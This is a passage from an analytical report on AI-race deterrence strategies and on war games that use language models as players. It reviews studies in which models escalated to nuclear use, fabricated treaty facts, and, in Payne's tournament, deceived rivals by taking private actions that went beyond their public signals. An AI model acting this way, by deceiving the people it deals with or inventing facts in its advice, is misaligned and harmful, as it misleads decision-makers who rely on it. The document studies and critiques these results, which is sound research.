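A second dispute is about whether a state could tell when to act. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that a recursion might be over before rivals could respond. A state could also approach it in steps so small that none would justify an attack. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign spies know less. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also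 argues that the proposal understates how hard it would be for rivals to observe progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a recursion inside a data centre would be harder to notice than a blackout, and the absence of an attack on the grid doesn't show that the vague threat prevented one.

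Abecassis also considers the plan circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with ordinary spying and move gradually towards verification. That could happen, but the early period would then be the most dangerous, because states would be making threats with the poorest information.

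The critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined rival. MIRI points out that developers can restart a spoiled training run from the last good copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis argues that if sabotage only causes delay, a state would have to threaten wider punishment to deter its rival, which would make escalation more likely.

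Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, one of them the AI 2027 game, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both countries continued more slowly, and he had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and the result also partly reflects the umpires' beliefs about sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is still worthwhile, since the threat forces a rival to spend money on protection and shows how far it is willing to go. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but it is a more modest claim than the original one, that no state would dare to bid for dominance. In the formula, a delay counts towards s only if Blue uses the time to prevent the decisive lead. If Red is four months ahead and sabotage delays it by two months, Red is still two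 months ahead.

The most serious charge against threatening sabotage is that it would make war more likely. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat unilateral and coercive, and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that seeking total dominance is coercive, and that the danger comes from the race, with or without their proposal. Neither side can settle this by argument alone, because the answer depends on how leaders would behave under each policy. Researchers can at least use a game to compare how groups of players behave in the same race with and without a declared policy of sabotage.

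The other disputed premises can also become settings that differ between groups.

| Disputed premise | What to vary | Result that would count against the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A recursion gives rivals time to respond | Whether it takes two weeks, six months or two years | Players act in time only in the slowest version |
| Rivals can recognise it | How often intelligence reports a recursion that isn't happening | Players often sabotage harmless projects |
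| Red lines can be vague | Whether Blue's warning names a specific activity or just "destabilising AI" | Red crosses the vague line without realising it |
| Sabotage is enough to deter | Whether an attack delays Red by two weeks, four months or a year | Red keeps racing even when it expects the longest delay |
| Threats lead to inspections | Whether Blue's request for an inspection comes with a threat | Red hides its work more often after a threat |
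| Sabotage can stay limited | Whether attacks may reach targets outside AI | Small attacks usually lead to larger ones |

Red's players must know no more about which version they are in than their own government would. The designer should also consider adding a third team. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. A game with only American and Chinese teams would not show whether the arrangement between them alarms Russia.

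### Preparing to survive a rival's lead

A government could instead try to make a rival's lead less dangerous. In Frelinger and Mueller's version, the AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing military AI, and try to keep its long-term options open whatever course the technology takes. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, and is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

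In the original example, if defences cut Blue's loss from a rival's lead from 100 to 50, Blue's threshold for sabotage would rise from 40 to 80 per cent. If Blue's data centres also became harder to damage, cutting a Red attack's chance of success from 50 to 25 per cent, Red's threshold would rise from 40 to 80 per cent too. Both sides could then hold back when they saw evidence that would otherwise have led them to attack. The strategy is weakest if a lead grows faster than anyone can build defences against it, so a fair test has to include some runs in which that happens.

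Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence about rivals, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare society for accidents and attacks involving AI. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, but he thinks the promises could be a basis for further measures.

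Both strategies conflict with MAIM over whether a state should protect its AI programme. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody can knock it out. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a rival does this and refuses inspections, they would treat it as ample confirmation of hostile intent. A new bunker could therefore look like either a sensible precaution or a reason to attack.

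An organiser can use one inject to test whether a group's policy towards a rival changes how its players interpret the rival's moves. Red starts moving its AI chips into several small, well-protected sites. Half the Blue groups have a policy of sabotaging dangerous projects, and the other half have a policy of riding out a rival's progress. Before the group discusses what to do, each player writes down why they think Red is moving its chips. The policy has changed their interpretation if players in the sabotage groups are much more likely to write that Red is preparing a bid for dominance.

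The designer should also make protection and concealment separate moves. Spare power equipment and better network security make a data centre harder to sabotage, and they don't hide anything. Spreading the chips across secret sites also protects them, but it makes an inspection much less useful. If the menu combines these measures into one move called "improve resilience", players can't choose protection without concealment.

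### What the race models add

Abraham and colleagues use a simple model to ask when two countries would rather develop AGI carefully. Each chooses between a baseline speed and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is below 50 per cent. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to reflect the added danger, such as losing control of the AGI or a war between great powers.

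The table shows one country's average payoff for each combination. The example numbers are for A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3.

| This country | Its rival | Average payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 56 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 24 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 40 |

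When c is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 by being careful. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. It occurs when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side, which equals 16 in this example, is what a country gains by accelerating against a careful rival, before accounting for the danger. When c is above 16, the game becomes a *coordination game*, in which a country does best by matching its rival's choice, whether that is to be careful or to accelerate.

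Trust still matters in the coordination game. When c is 20, a careful country gains 4 if its rival is careful too, but loses 16 if the rival accelerates. A country should therefore be careful only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will be. Officials on both sides could agree that racing is too dangerous and still race because neither side is sure enough of the other. Inspections and a hotline could help in this game, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a country would accelerate even if it were certain that its rival was being careful.

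Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any of them. Suppose c is 10 and each country commits to one speed until AGI arrives. For cooperation to hold when the chance of AGI is 10 per cent a round, each country must get about 0.7 more per round in ordinary benefits from AI by being careful together than by accelerating alone. When the chance is 50 per cent, it must get 6 more. Cooperation gets harder as AGI seems nearer, and an organiser can test this by telling some groups that AGI is years away and others that it could arrive next turn.

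Designers should also take care that a known ending does not discourage cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, both sides have reason to cheat in that round because no later round remains in which to punish them. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Players who know that the game ends after the sixth turn may therefore break a pause for a reason that real governments would not have. The control team can avoid this by rolling a die after each turn to decide whether play continues.

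The model assumes that both countries have the same payoffs and know all of them, and that one of the two will certainly build AGI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), drops the assumption that the countries are equal. Its states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, with racing assumed to carry a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Depending on the settings, both pause, both race, both would like to pause but need to trust each other, or the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

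Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most tempting when the two sides are nearly level, and that doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive. Games that test a joint pause should therefore vary the gap between the sides. A designer could give some groups equal programmes and others a one-year gap, then see who proposes a pause and who cheats on it.

Root adds hostile action to the race. In his first model, the United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. He then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. When he includes growing risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong aims, cooperation to stop the spread of dangerous AI becomes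 possible.

In both RAND models, a shared danger can make cooperation rational. Repeated play can support cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues but adds to the instability in Root's. The effect of a long game therefore depends on what players can do to each other between rounds. Extra turns may not build trust if they also give players more chances to attack.

### Testing the US-China incident channel

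After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would have a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Reuters reported. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". As of early October, the next exchange was due by November. War games could help officials decide what the channel needs before they have to use it in a crisis.

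A call that only lets Red deny having a secret project will hardly change Blue's belief that one exists. If a guilty Red would deny it 95 per cent of the time and an innocent Red always would, a denial should lower Blue's belief only from 64 to 63 per cent. To bring it down to the 40 per cent threshold in the original example, Red would have to offer something that a guilty Red could provide at most 37.5 per cent as often as an innocent one. For example, if an innocent Red would admit inspectors to the suspected site 80 per cent of the time, admitting them would be enough only if a guilty Red could do so at most 30 per cent of the time.

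Talking can also be worthwhile if it has a modest chance of making Red stop. With q at 64 per cent, Blue's expected loss from doing nothing is 64. Sabotage halves that but adds 20 for escalation, making 52. A call with a 25 per cent chance of ending the project would reduce the expected loss to 48, even if it warned Red and made later sabotage impossible. The call is better than sabotage if that chance is above about 19 per cent.

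But a working hotline could also make sabotage more tempting. In the example with retaliation, a 50 per cent chance that Red would strike back brought C to 40 and persuaded Blue to wait. If Blue could call Red just after an attack to explain that it was limited, and this cut the chance of retaliation to 20 per cent, C would fall to 28 and the threshold would fall from 80 to 56 per cent. A Blue government at 64 per cent would then attack. Organisers would miss this effect if they counted only the crises that a call calmed down.

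A useful test needs live teams for both countries and the same opening incident in every run. For example, an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory is inside the control systems of an American power company. Each pair of teams then plays one of three versions:

1. They have no special channel and must use ordinary diplomacy.
2. They have a channel between duty officers, who can pass on messages but can't promise anything.
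3. They have a channel between senior officials, who can also share the agent's logs or offer an inspection.

The organisers record when each side first calls, what it believes before and after the call, and whether it orders an attack while waiting for an answer. Some runs should have Red order the intrusion, and others should have it lose control of the agent. A channel that calms Blue equally in both cases would prevent some mistaken attacks, but it would also help Red when it had ordered the intrusion.

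In some runs, Blue's calls to Beijing should go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call between the two defence chiefs, according to the Pentagon. The control team could delay an answer by six hours, on the grounds that the Chinese official needs the leadership's permission to speak, and see whether Blue takes the silence as a sign of guilt. Other runs should start with an American AI agent inside a Chinese network. Blue then has to decide whether to tell Beijing about an accident it may not have noticed, which is harder than asking Beijing to explain an accident of its own.

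Before play, each team should also write down which events it would report and which it would expect the other side to report. An American team might list an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory but leave out an unexpected jump in a model's hacking ability, the event a Chinese team might most want to hear about. Any event that only one team lists is worth raising when the two governments next meet.

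## Using language models as players

A thorough test of the US-China incident channel would take more play than anyone could arrange with people. The game would need 12 versions to cover three kinds of channel, whether or not someone ordered the intrusion, and whether the AI agent was American or Chinese. Running each version 20 times, with two teams of 13 people playing for two hours, would take about 12,500 hours of players' time, compared with about 1,400 for RAND's first 52 Day After AGI sessions.

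Language models can play all 240 runs without the organiser having to schedule human players. The organiser can then change one sentence of the scenario and run the whole set again. League and Dawson argue that even a well-funded programme of human games would be too small to separate the effects of the players, the umpires and the rules. Using models as players makes large enough experiments practical, but the results show how the models behave, and researchers need separate evidence to tell whether people would behave the same way.

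### How a model player works

A program has to turn the game into text for the model, and then turn the model's answer back into a move. Each turn, the program sends a prompt that contains:

- a role, such as the leader of China, with the leader's aims, temperament and powers;
- the scenario and the latest injects;
- a memory of earlier turns, since the model keeps nothing between requests unless the program sends it again;
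- instructions for moving, either by picking from a menu or by writing an order in free text.

A model "chooses" a move only in the sense that its answer names one. The program then logs the prompt and the answer, determines the move's effects, and starts the next turn.

Each part of the setup can change the result. A menu makes moves easy to count, but it rules out any offer the designer didn't think of. Free text allows such offers, but an umpire, often another model, then has to decide what they achieve. If the program sends a model only the last five turns, the model has no record in turn 8 that its rival promised a pause in turn 1.

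A main attraction of language models as players is that the log can include their stated reasons for every move, but those reasons may not be what produced the move. A designer can ask for an assessment before the decision so that the model can't write it to fit a move it has already named, though the order alone doesn't prove that the assessment caused the decision.

### Models and experts in the same crisis

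In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues tested several language models in simplified military and diplomatic crises and found that the models tended to escalate. The study led other researchers to expect escalation from model players, but it couldn't show whether people would have escalated too.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, three OpenAI models that are now old. Both groups played the same crisis, in which an American carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The team advises the President on when to fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second move, the weapon has misfired and caused casualties on the Chinese boats. Each model played 80 games for each version of the instructions, simulating a whole team of six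 and its discussion.

The two moves offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequency on 16 of them (76 per cent), GPT-4 on ten (48 per cent) and GPT-4o on nine (43 per cent). A match means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, though there could still be a moderate one. The count also treats every action as equally important. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, yet it was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels. A designer who cares about one decision, such as whether to sabotage a data centre, therefore needs to compare people and models on that decision.

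The models did better at showing which changes to the scenario mattered. China's posture affected the experts' responses, while the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the same three results, and GPT-3.5 differed only on training. This is encouraging, since designers often care more about whether a change matters than about how often people choose each action. But two of the three human results were findings of no effect, and a model can match those simply by not responding to the change.

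The simulated discussions were poor. Lamparth and colleagues note their "farcical harmony", and even casting players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the teams did. In a real meeting, one stubborn hawk can change the group's advice. Anyone who tells a model to play a cautious Chinese official should first check that the word "cautious" changes its moves.

A related game used only people as players. In *AI Gone Awry Game*, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas asked participants from government, the military, industry and universities how best to use a new AI tool as tensions rose between China and the United States over Taiwan. The game ran from August 2023 to November 2024. All three also worked on *Human vs. Machine*, which has a similar setting. It is unclear from the Hoover Institution's catalogue entry whether the two projects share players, so it would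 be a mistake to count the game as a second, independent sample. The entry includes no results. Researchers could still use the game as a human baseline by giving its briefing and choices to current models and comparing their answers with the original players'.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play much longer crises against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

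Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores Payne assigned to them, which ran up to 1,000. When a model chose an action at a nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would escalate the action by one to three steps, and only that side knew about the accident.

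The wins in the table leave out the games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use | Actions that matched its signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 50% |

Payne reports that language models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war happened three times in these games. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times, accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. The senior Americans in Pauly's records used nuclear weapons in two of 26 games, though under very different rules.

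The 95 per cent figure probably overstates how often models chose to use a nuclear weapon. It appears to count every action scored at 450 or above, and two of those actions are threats, one to destroy major cities and one described as a final warning. A model that went straight to one of these threats would count as having used a nuclear weapon. An accident could also have raised a lower-scored threat to 450 or above.

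Payne found a good deal of deception. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced at middling levels of escalation, and 60 per cent did at high levels. Gemini was unreliable throughout. Payne calls the deception spontaneous, but the models had to choose a public signal and a private action separately, which encourages mismatches between them. The profile of one of the two leaders also described him as cunning and unpredictable. Payne answers that the models played both leaders and kept their own styles, which largely deals with the objection about the profile but not the one about the format.

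One of his examples also looks weaker than he suggests. He describes GPT-5.2 building a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then striking, but on the decisive turn it chose the nuclear campaign it had signalled, and an accident escalated that to all-out war.

The most striking difference was between games with and without a deadline. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne concludes that a model which looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. That is sensible, but the deadline may not have caused the difference, because the games with deadlines also used different and more alarming scenarios. One briefing included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another scenario, the regime was threatened with destruction and the briefing included the phrase "all options must be considered".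 Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Playing each scenario both with and without its deadline would separate them, and the same test would suit a game in which a rival is due to reach AGI within twelve months.

The rules also rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Threats against cities earned their full value only after one side had reached the level of nuclear use. No rule let the two sides end the crisis by agreement, so a concession couldn't lead to a settlement, and it usually lost territory. The record of past turns available to the models showed the effect on territory. This may help explain why no model ever picked any of the eight concessions on the menu, which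 Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming.

### What an explicit aim changes

After reading Rivera's and Payne's results, League and Dawson expected their own model players to escalate. But in the first two versions of their border crisis, the two states went no further than nuclear demonstrations. They went further in the third version, in which the designers told one state to settle the dispute on its own terms.

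League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets. They contrast this with the view of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame the models' training text, which they think contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. Payne thinks GPT-5.2's restraint may come from later training, in which people reward the answers they prefer, though he can't prove this from outside OpenAI.

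League and Dawson point out that their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since it set no goals at first and let players write their own moves. They don't know which difference mattered. Their third version added an aim but kept free text, and it ended in nuclear use, so models can reach that point without a menu that lists nuclear strikes. If their few runs are representative, adding the aim was enough to produce nuclear use. Nobody has shown what models would do with a menu but no aim, and Payne's scoring rule is another difference between the games.

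But aims and rules can't explain everything, because an aim that pushes one model towards war may barely affect another. In Payne's alliance-test scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the game reached a threat against cities and ended in 16 turns.

Instructions can make a model less restrained even when they tell it to avoid escalation. Lamparth and colleagues tested their briefing with and without three priorities from the President: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely to order crews to hold fire unless fired upon. The models may have given most weight to the first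 priority.

Leaving out the aim isn't neutral either, since real leaders have aims, which often conflict. In a game about an AI lead, the organiser could compare three instructions to the Chinese player: no stated aim, "keep the country secure and avoid war", and "reach AGI before the United States". With three models and both kinds of move, this makes 18 combinations, or 360 runs at 20 each. If sabotage is common only under the last instruction, the result mostly shows the effect of that instruction. If it is common in all 18 combinations, a likelier cause is the scenario's description of the value of a lead.

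### A model playing Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which the designers' instructions pushed the model towards restraint. George Mason University's National Security Institute held the game in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played the alliance, and ChatGPT played Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort has anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

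The prompt weighted Russia's priorities and institutions, and penalised moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home. The model kept up pressure without starting a war. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. In response, some of the attachés wanted to press on, while others feared losing the public argument.

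The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia thought the moves were coherent but the player was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or took a sharply disproportionate step. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty for escalation and partly to language models' tendency to give measured, consensus-style answers. Payne's models used nuclear weapons under rules that rewarded escalation, so the tendency Wolfe describes evidently does not hold under every set of rules.

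The model also made factual errors. It justified a "safety zone" by citing a maritime treaty that doesn't provide for one, and it offered Poland better terms on gas shipments that Russia doesn't make. A gamemaster who was checking its output for obvious mistakes let both through. In a game about AI, where few players know the technical details, an invented fact about chips or training runs could easily decide the argument.

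The exercise tested whether informed people found the moves plausible and whether those moves forced hard choices on the alliance. It had no human team playing Russia for comparison, and it can't show that Moscow would act this way. Wolfe recommends adding a profile of the leader, with triggers such as humiliation that make him take larger risks. That might satisfy the specialists, but if the designers script an outburst after every humiliation, the outburst reflects their own theory of Russia, and the game can't confirm that theory.

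### The House exercise

CSIS built Red Kraken, the agent that members of Congress faced in July 2026, to play a single opponent. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) says that Red Kraken's training drew on public information about both Chinese and American cyber strategy. According to CSIS, a second agent predicted American moves. The lawmakers had to decide which transport networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that run them, and whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

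In the first of the game's three moves, Red Kraken attacked West Coast ports. In the second, it attacked the ports again, along with the logistics software and technology firms that serve them. In the third, it attacked undefended AI systems that forecast demand and route cargo, to corrupt the information behind American decisions. CSIS says this adaptation made the game more realistic, and recommends that Congress use such agents to test draft laws.

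The exercise tested how one group of lawmakers spread its defences against an attacker that adjusted to them, but not whether Beijing would pick the same targets. Since the token rule favoured any attacker that looked for gaps, one simple check would be to replay the lawmakers' moves against a short program that always attacks the least defended target, and see whether it does as much damage as the original attacker did. A team of China specialists could then play the same three moves to see whether they choose different targets.

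The committee also wanted to examine what would follow if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos, Anthropic's model known for its hacking ability. The organisers would need to run the same crisis with a China that lacked such a system to measure the difference, and neither account mentions such a run. Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members' participation, said afterwards that Taiwan was ill-prepared and that this was the time for the United States to gain a decisive lead in AI. He may have good reasons for these views from the many briefings he has received, but the game does not provide any, since its published accounts describe no Taiwanese team and no choice about the AI race.

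### AI assistants for human players

A model can also advise the people who play. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes work by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with American intelligence agencies. The Snow Globe program uses language models to play, write injects or adjudicate in games with free-text moves. In April 2025, six people used it to work out a response to an international crisis. Each had help from GPT-4o in a chosen character, such as "Pacifist", "Aggressor" or "Strategist".

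The players liked their assistants and rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters said the assistants had helped them or their team achieve their goals, and three-quarters said the assistants had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. These figures can't come from six complete answers, because three-quarters of six isn't a whole number, but they would fit four.

The game tested how people work with an assistant but had no comparison group without one, so it can't show that the advice improved anyone's decisions. All who answered said their assistant "seemed accurate", but only one player, the most experienced with AI, asked for its sources. An organiser could measure whether players verify the advice by planting one false claim about a rival's AI programme in the assistant's answers and recording who checks it.

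Before the main game, the team tried a small model called Mistral 7B. It often leaned towards negotiation even when its assigned character was supposed to do otherwise, and GPT-3.5 did so less. Mistral's behaviour is a counterexample to the idea that language models are naturally warlike. The difference between the two models also means that advisers with the same label can give different advice.

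Brennan and colleagues see a benefit in models' tendency to make things up, because a game with free moves needs someone to invent plausible consequences. This works if the inventions are consistent with the facts the control team has fixed. In a game about an AI lead, a model acting as umpire might rule that a cyberattack has set China back by a year. Someone on the control team should check each ruling against those facts before any player sees it.

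### Rules for using model players

Runs with language models are most useful before people play the game. A hundred runs may show that one move always wins, that players never have a reason to call the hotline, or that the outcome depends almost entirely on the doubling time. The designer can then fix these faults and save the human runs for the settings that seem to matter. A few further rules apply if the results are also meant as evidence.

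1. Use several models from different developers and report each one separately. An average of Payne's three would have hidden almost everything interesting about them. Repeat the test when new models appear, since newer ones have already replaced all three of his.
2. Reword the prompt without changing its meaning, and shuffle the order of the menu. If this changes the rate of sabotage more than the policy under study does, the organiser can't credit the policy with the difference.
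3. Vary the aim and the scoring on purpose, and publish both in full. A reader who sees only that "the models escalated" can't tell whether the game paid them to.
4. Have people play some of the same versions, with the same briefing and choices. Without this, even a very large set of model runs says nothing reliable about people.
5. Keep the exact model version, every prompt and answer, and every ruling by an umpire, so that others can repeat the work.

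Comparisons between models and human players should measure how a change to the game affects behaviour, as well as the overall rate of each action. Suppose models order sabotage in 80 per cent of runs without a hotline and 60 per cent with one, while human groups do so in 40 and 20 per cent. The models order sabotage far too often, but the hotline lowers the rate by 20 percentage points in both cases. An organiser could reasonably use the models to choose which other kinds of hotline to try next, then test the most promising with people.

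Even if a model's play closely matched that of human players, this would not justify treating its behaviour as a forecast of what leaders will do. The humans in the comparison are usually experts playing leaders. A real leader such as Xi Jinping also has rivals, memories and private information that no prompt contains, and he would have to live with the result. If GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, researchers should attribute that result to GPT-5.2 and not conclude that leaders under a deadline will do the same.

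Model behaviour is direct evidence only when a government plans to take advice from that model. League and Dawson expect AI to inform national security decisions at every level, so they want it in war games. An organiser can test whether the advice changes the orders players give by providing half the human groups with the assistant their ministry intends to use and the other half with none.

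## Reading the results

Suppose six groups of former officials play a game in which China seems close to AGI, and none of them recommends sabotage. The organisers have learned how roughly 80 people reasoned with this briefing, these options and these colleagues, but not how likely the United States is to sabotage a Chinese AI programme. That depends on whether such a crisis happens, how closely it resembles the scenario, and whether the officials in charge would make the same choices as the players.

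Forecasters are a better source of probabilities than war games because they estimate them directly, although they can be badly wrong. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, ran a pilot study to see how far skilled forecasters and subject experts agreed on the probability of nuclear use and further escalation. A game can help forecasters by showing ways a crisis might develop that they hadn't considered.

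### What a few runs can show

Six runs are also weak evidence of what similar groups would do in the same game. If the true rate of attack is p, the chance that n runs contain no attack is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least one time in 20 is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Statisticians call this a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound. The first four rows of the table use run counts from real games, some of which did include attacks.

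| Runs, none with an attack | The true rate could be as high as | Game with this many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | Robot Insurgency |
| 6 | 39% | Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise |
| 10 | 26% | RAND's scenario about an AI-designed virus |
| 43 | 7% | Intelligence Rising |
| 300 | 1% | None of these |

Mixed results are just as uncertain. If three of six groups attack, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent.

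These figures assume that the game never changed and that the runs were independent, which is often untrue. Three people facilitated the 43 games of Intelligence Rising. If the outcomes of games with the same facilitator have a correlation of even 0.1, the 43 games carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the bound rises from 7 to 15 per cent.

A few runs of a game can be enough to uncover a problem. If 30 per cent of groups would point out that nobody has the authority to shut down a private data centre, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one of four groups will do so. A single run can also refute a sweeping claim, such as the claim that no experienced official would consider sabotage.

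Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, make the best case for games with few runs. They see a war game as a way to draw out human judgement, so how and why the players decided matters as well as what they decided. An organiser might learn which intelligence reports players dismiss, or whether working in a team makes people more or less aggressive. Panda and Reddie therefore consider the discussion after play essential. Their argument is a good reason to run small games and to distrust a report that lists the players' decisions without their reasoning.

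### Experimental games

In a controlled experiment, the organisers assign players to different versions of a game at random, so that only chance determines how many hawks or sceptics end up in each. They also run enough games to tell a real difference from luck. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that helped develop SIGNAL, a game of this kind, says that earlier war games were often one-offs whose organisers may not have collected data rigorously. It suggests using experiments alongside traditional games.

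In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used the game SIGNAL to test whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Some strategists think these weapons help to deter limited attacks, while others fear that leaders would find them easier to use. Three players run the invented countries of Green, Purple and Orange on an online map of hexagons. Over five rounds, they compete to build towns and bases, gather resources and hold territory. Each round, they put down tokens and face-down cards to signal what they might do, sometimes as a bluff, and then choose which cards to play. Fixed rules decide the outcome, so it doesn't depend on an umpire's opinion.

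In total, 1,275 people played 425 games. Green and Purple always had large nuclear weapons, which destroy six hexagons. In 216 of the games, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroys one hexagon and another that disables equipment with an electromagnetic pulse.

The published coefficients imply that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73 per cent of games in both versions. The extra weapons raised the odds by 2 per cent, which could easily be chance. But the margin of error is about eight percentage points in either direction, so even 425 games are too few to rule out an effect.

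The 73 per cent is not a forecast either. SIGNAL's players were competing for points, and some were recruited through a university laboratory or a website for small paid jobs. Pauly's senior players used nuclear weapons in two of 26 games. The two versions of SIGNAL can still be compared fairly because they drew on the same kinds of player, but the result may not hold for officials.

SIGNAL's players also knew which round was the last, and nobody could retaliate in that round. If we ignore it, nuclear use falls to about 61 per cent of games without the extra weapons and 66 per cent of games with them. The gap is larger than before but still not statistically significant.

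Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people about similar crises, and here the small weapons had a large effect. About 64 per cent of respondents who had them recommended nuclear use, against 33 per cent of those who had only large ones. Part of the difference may come from the list of options, which the researchers matched to each respondent's weapons. Respondents could also choose as many options as they liked, and the effect on their first choice was smaller and not statistically significant. The survey also had no opponent who could hit back. A ministry that used only the survey would have been much more worried about small weapons than one that used only the game.

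As one check, Reddie and Goldblum repeat the analysis with the 850 players who had nuclear weapons, and get the same estimate with a smaller standard error. The larger sample doesn't appear to be separate evidence, because the figures are what we would expect if they had counted each game's result twice, once for Green and once for Purple.

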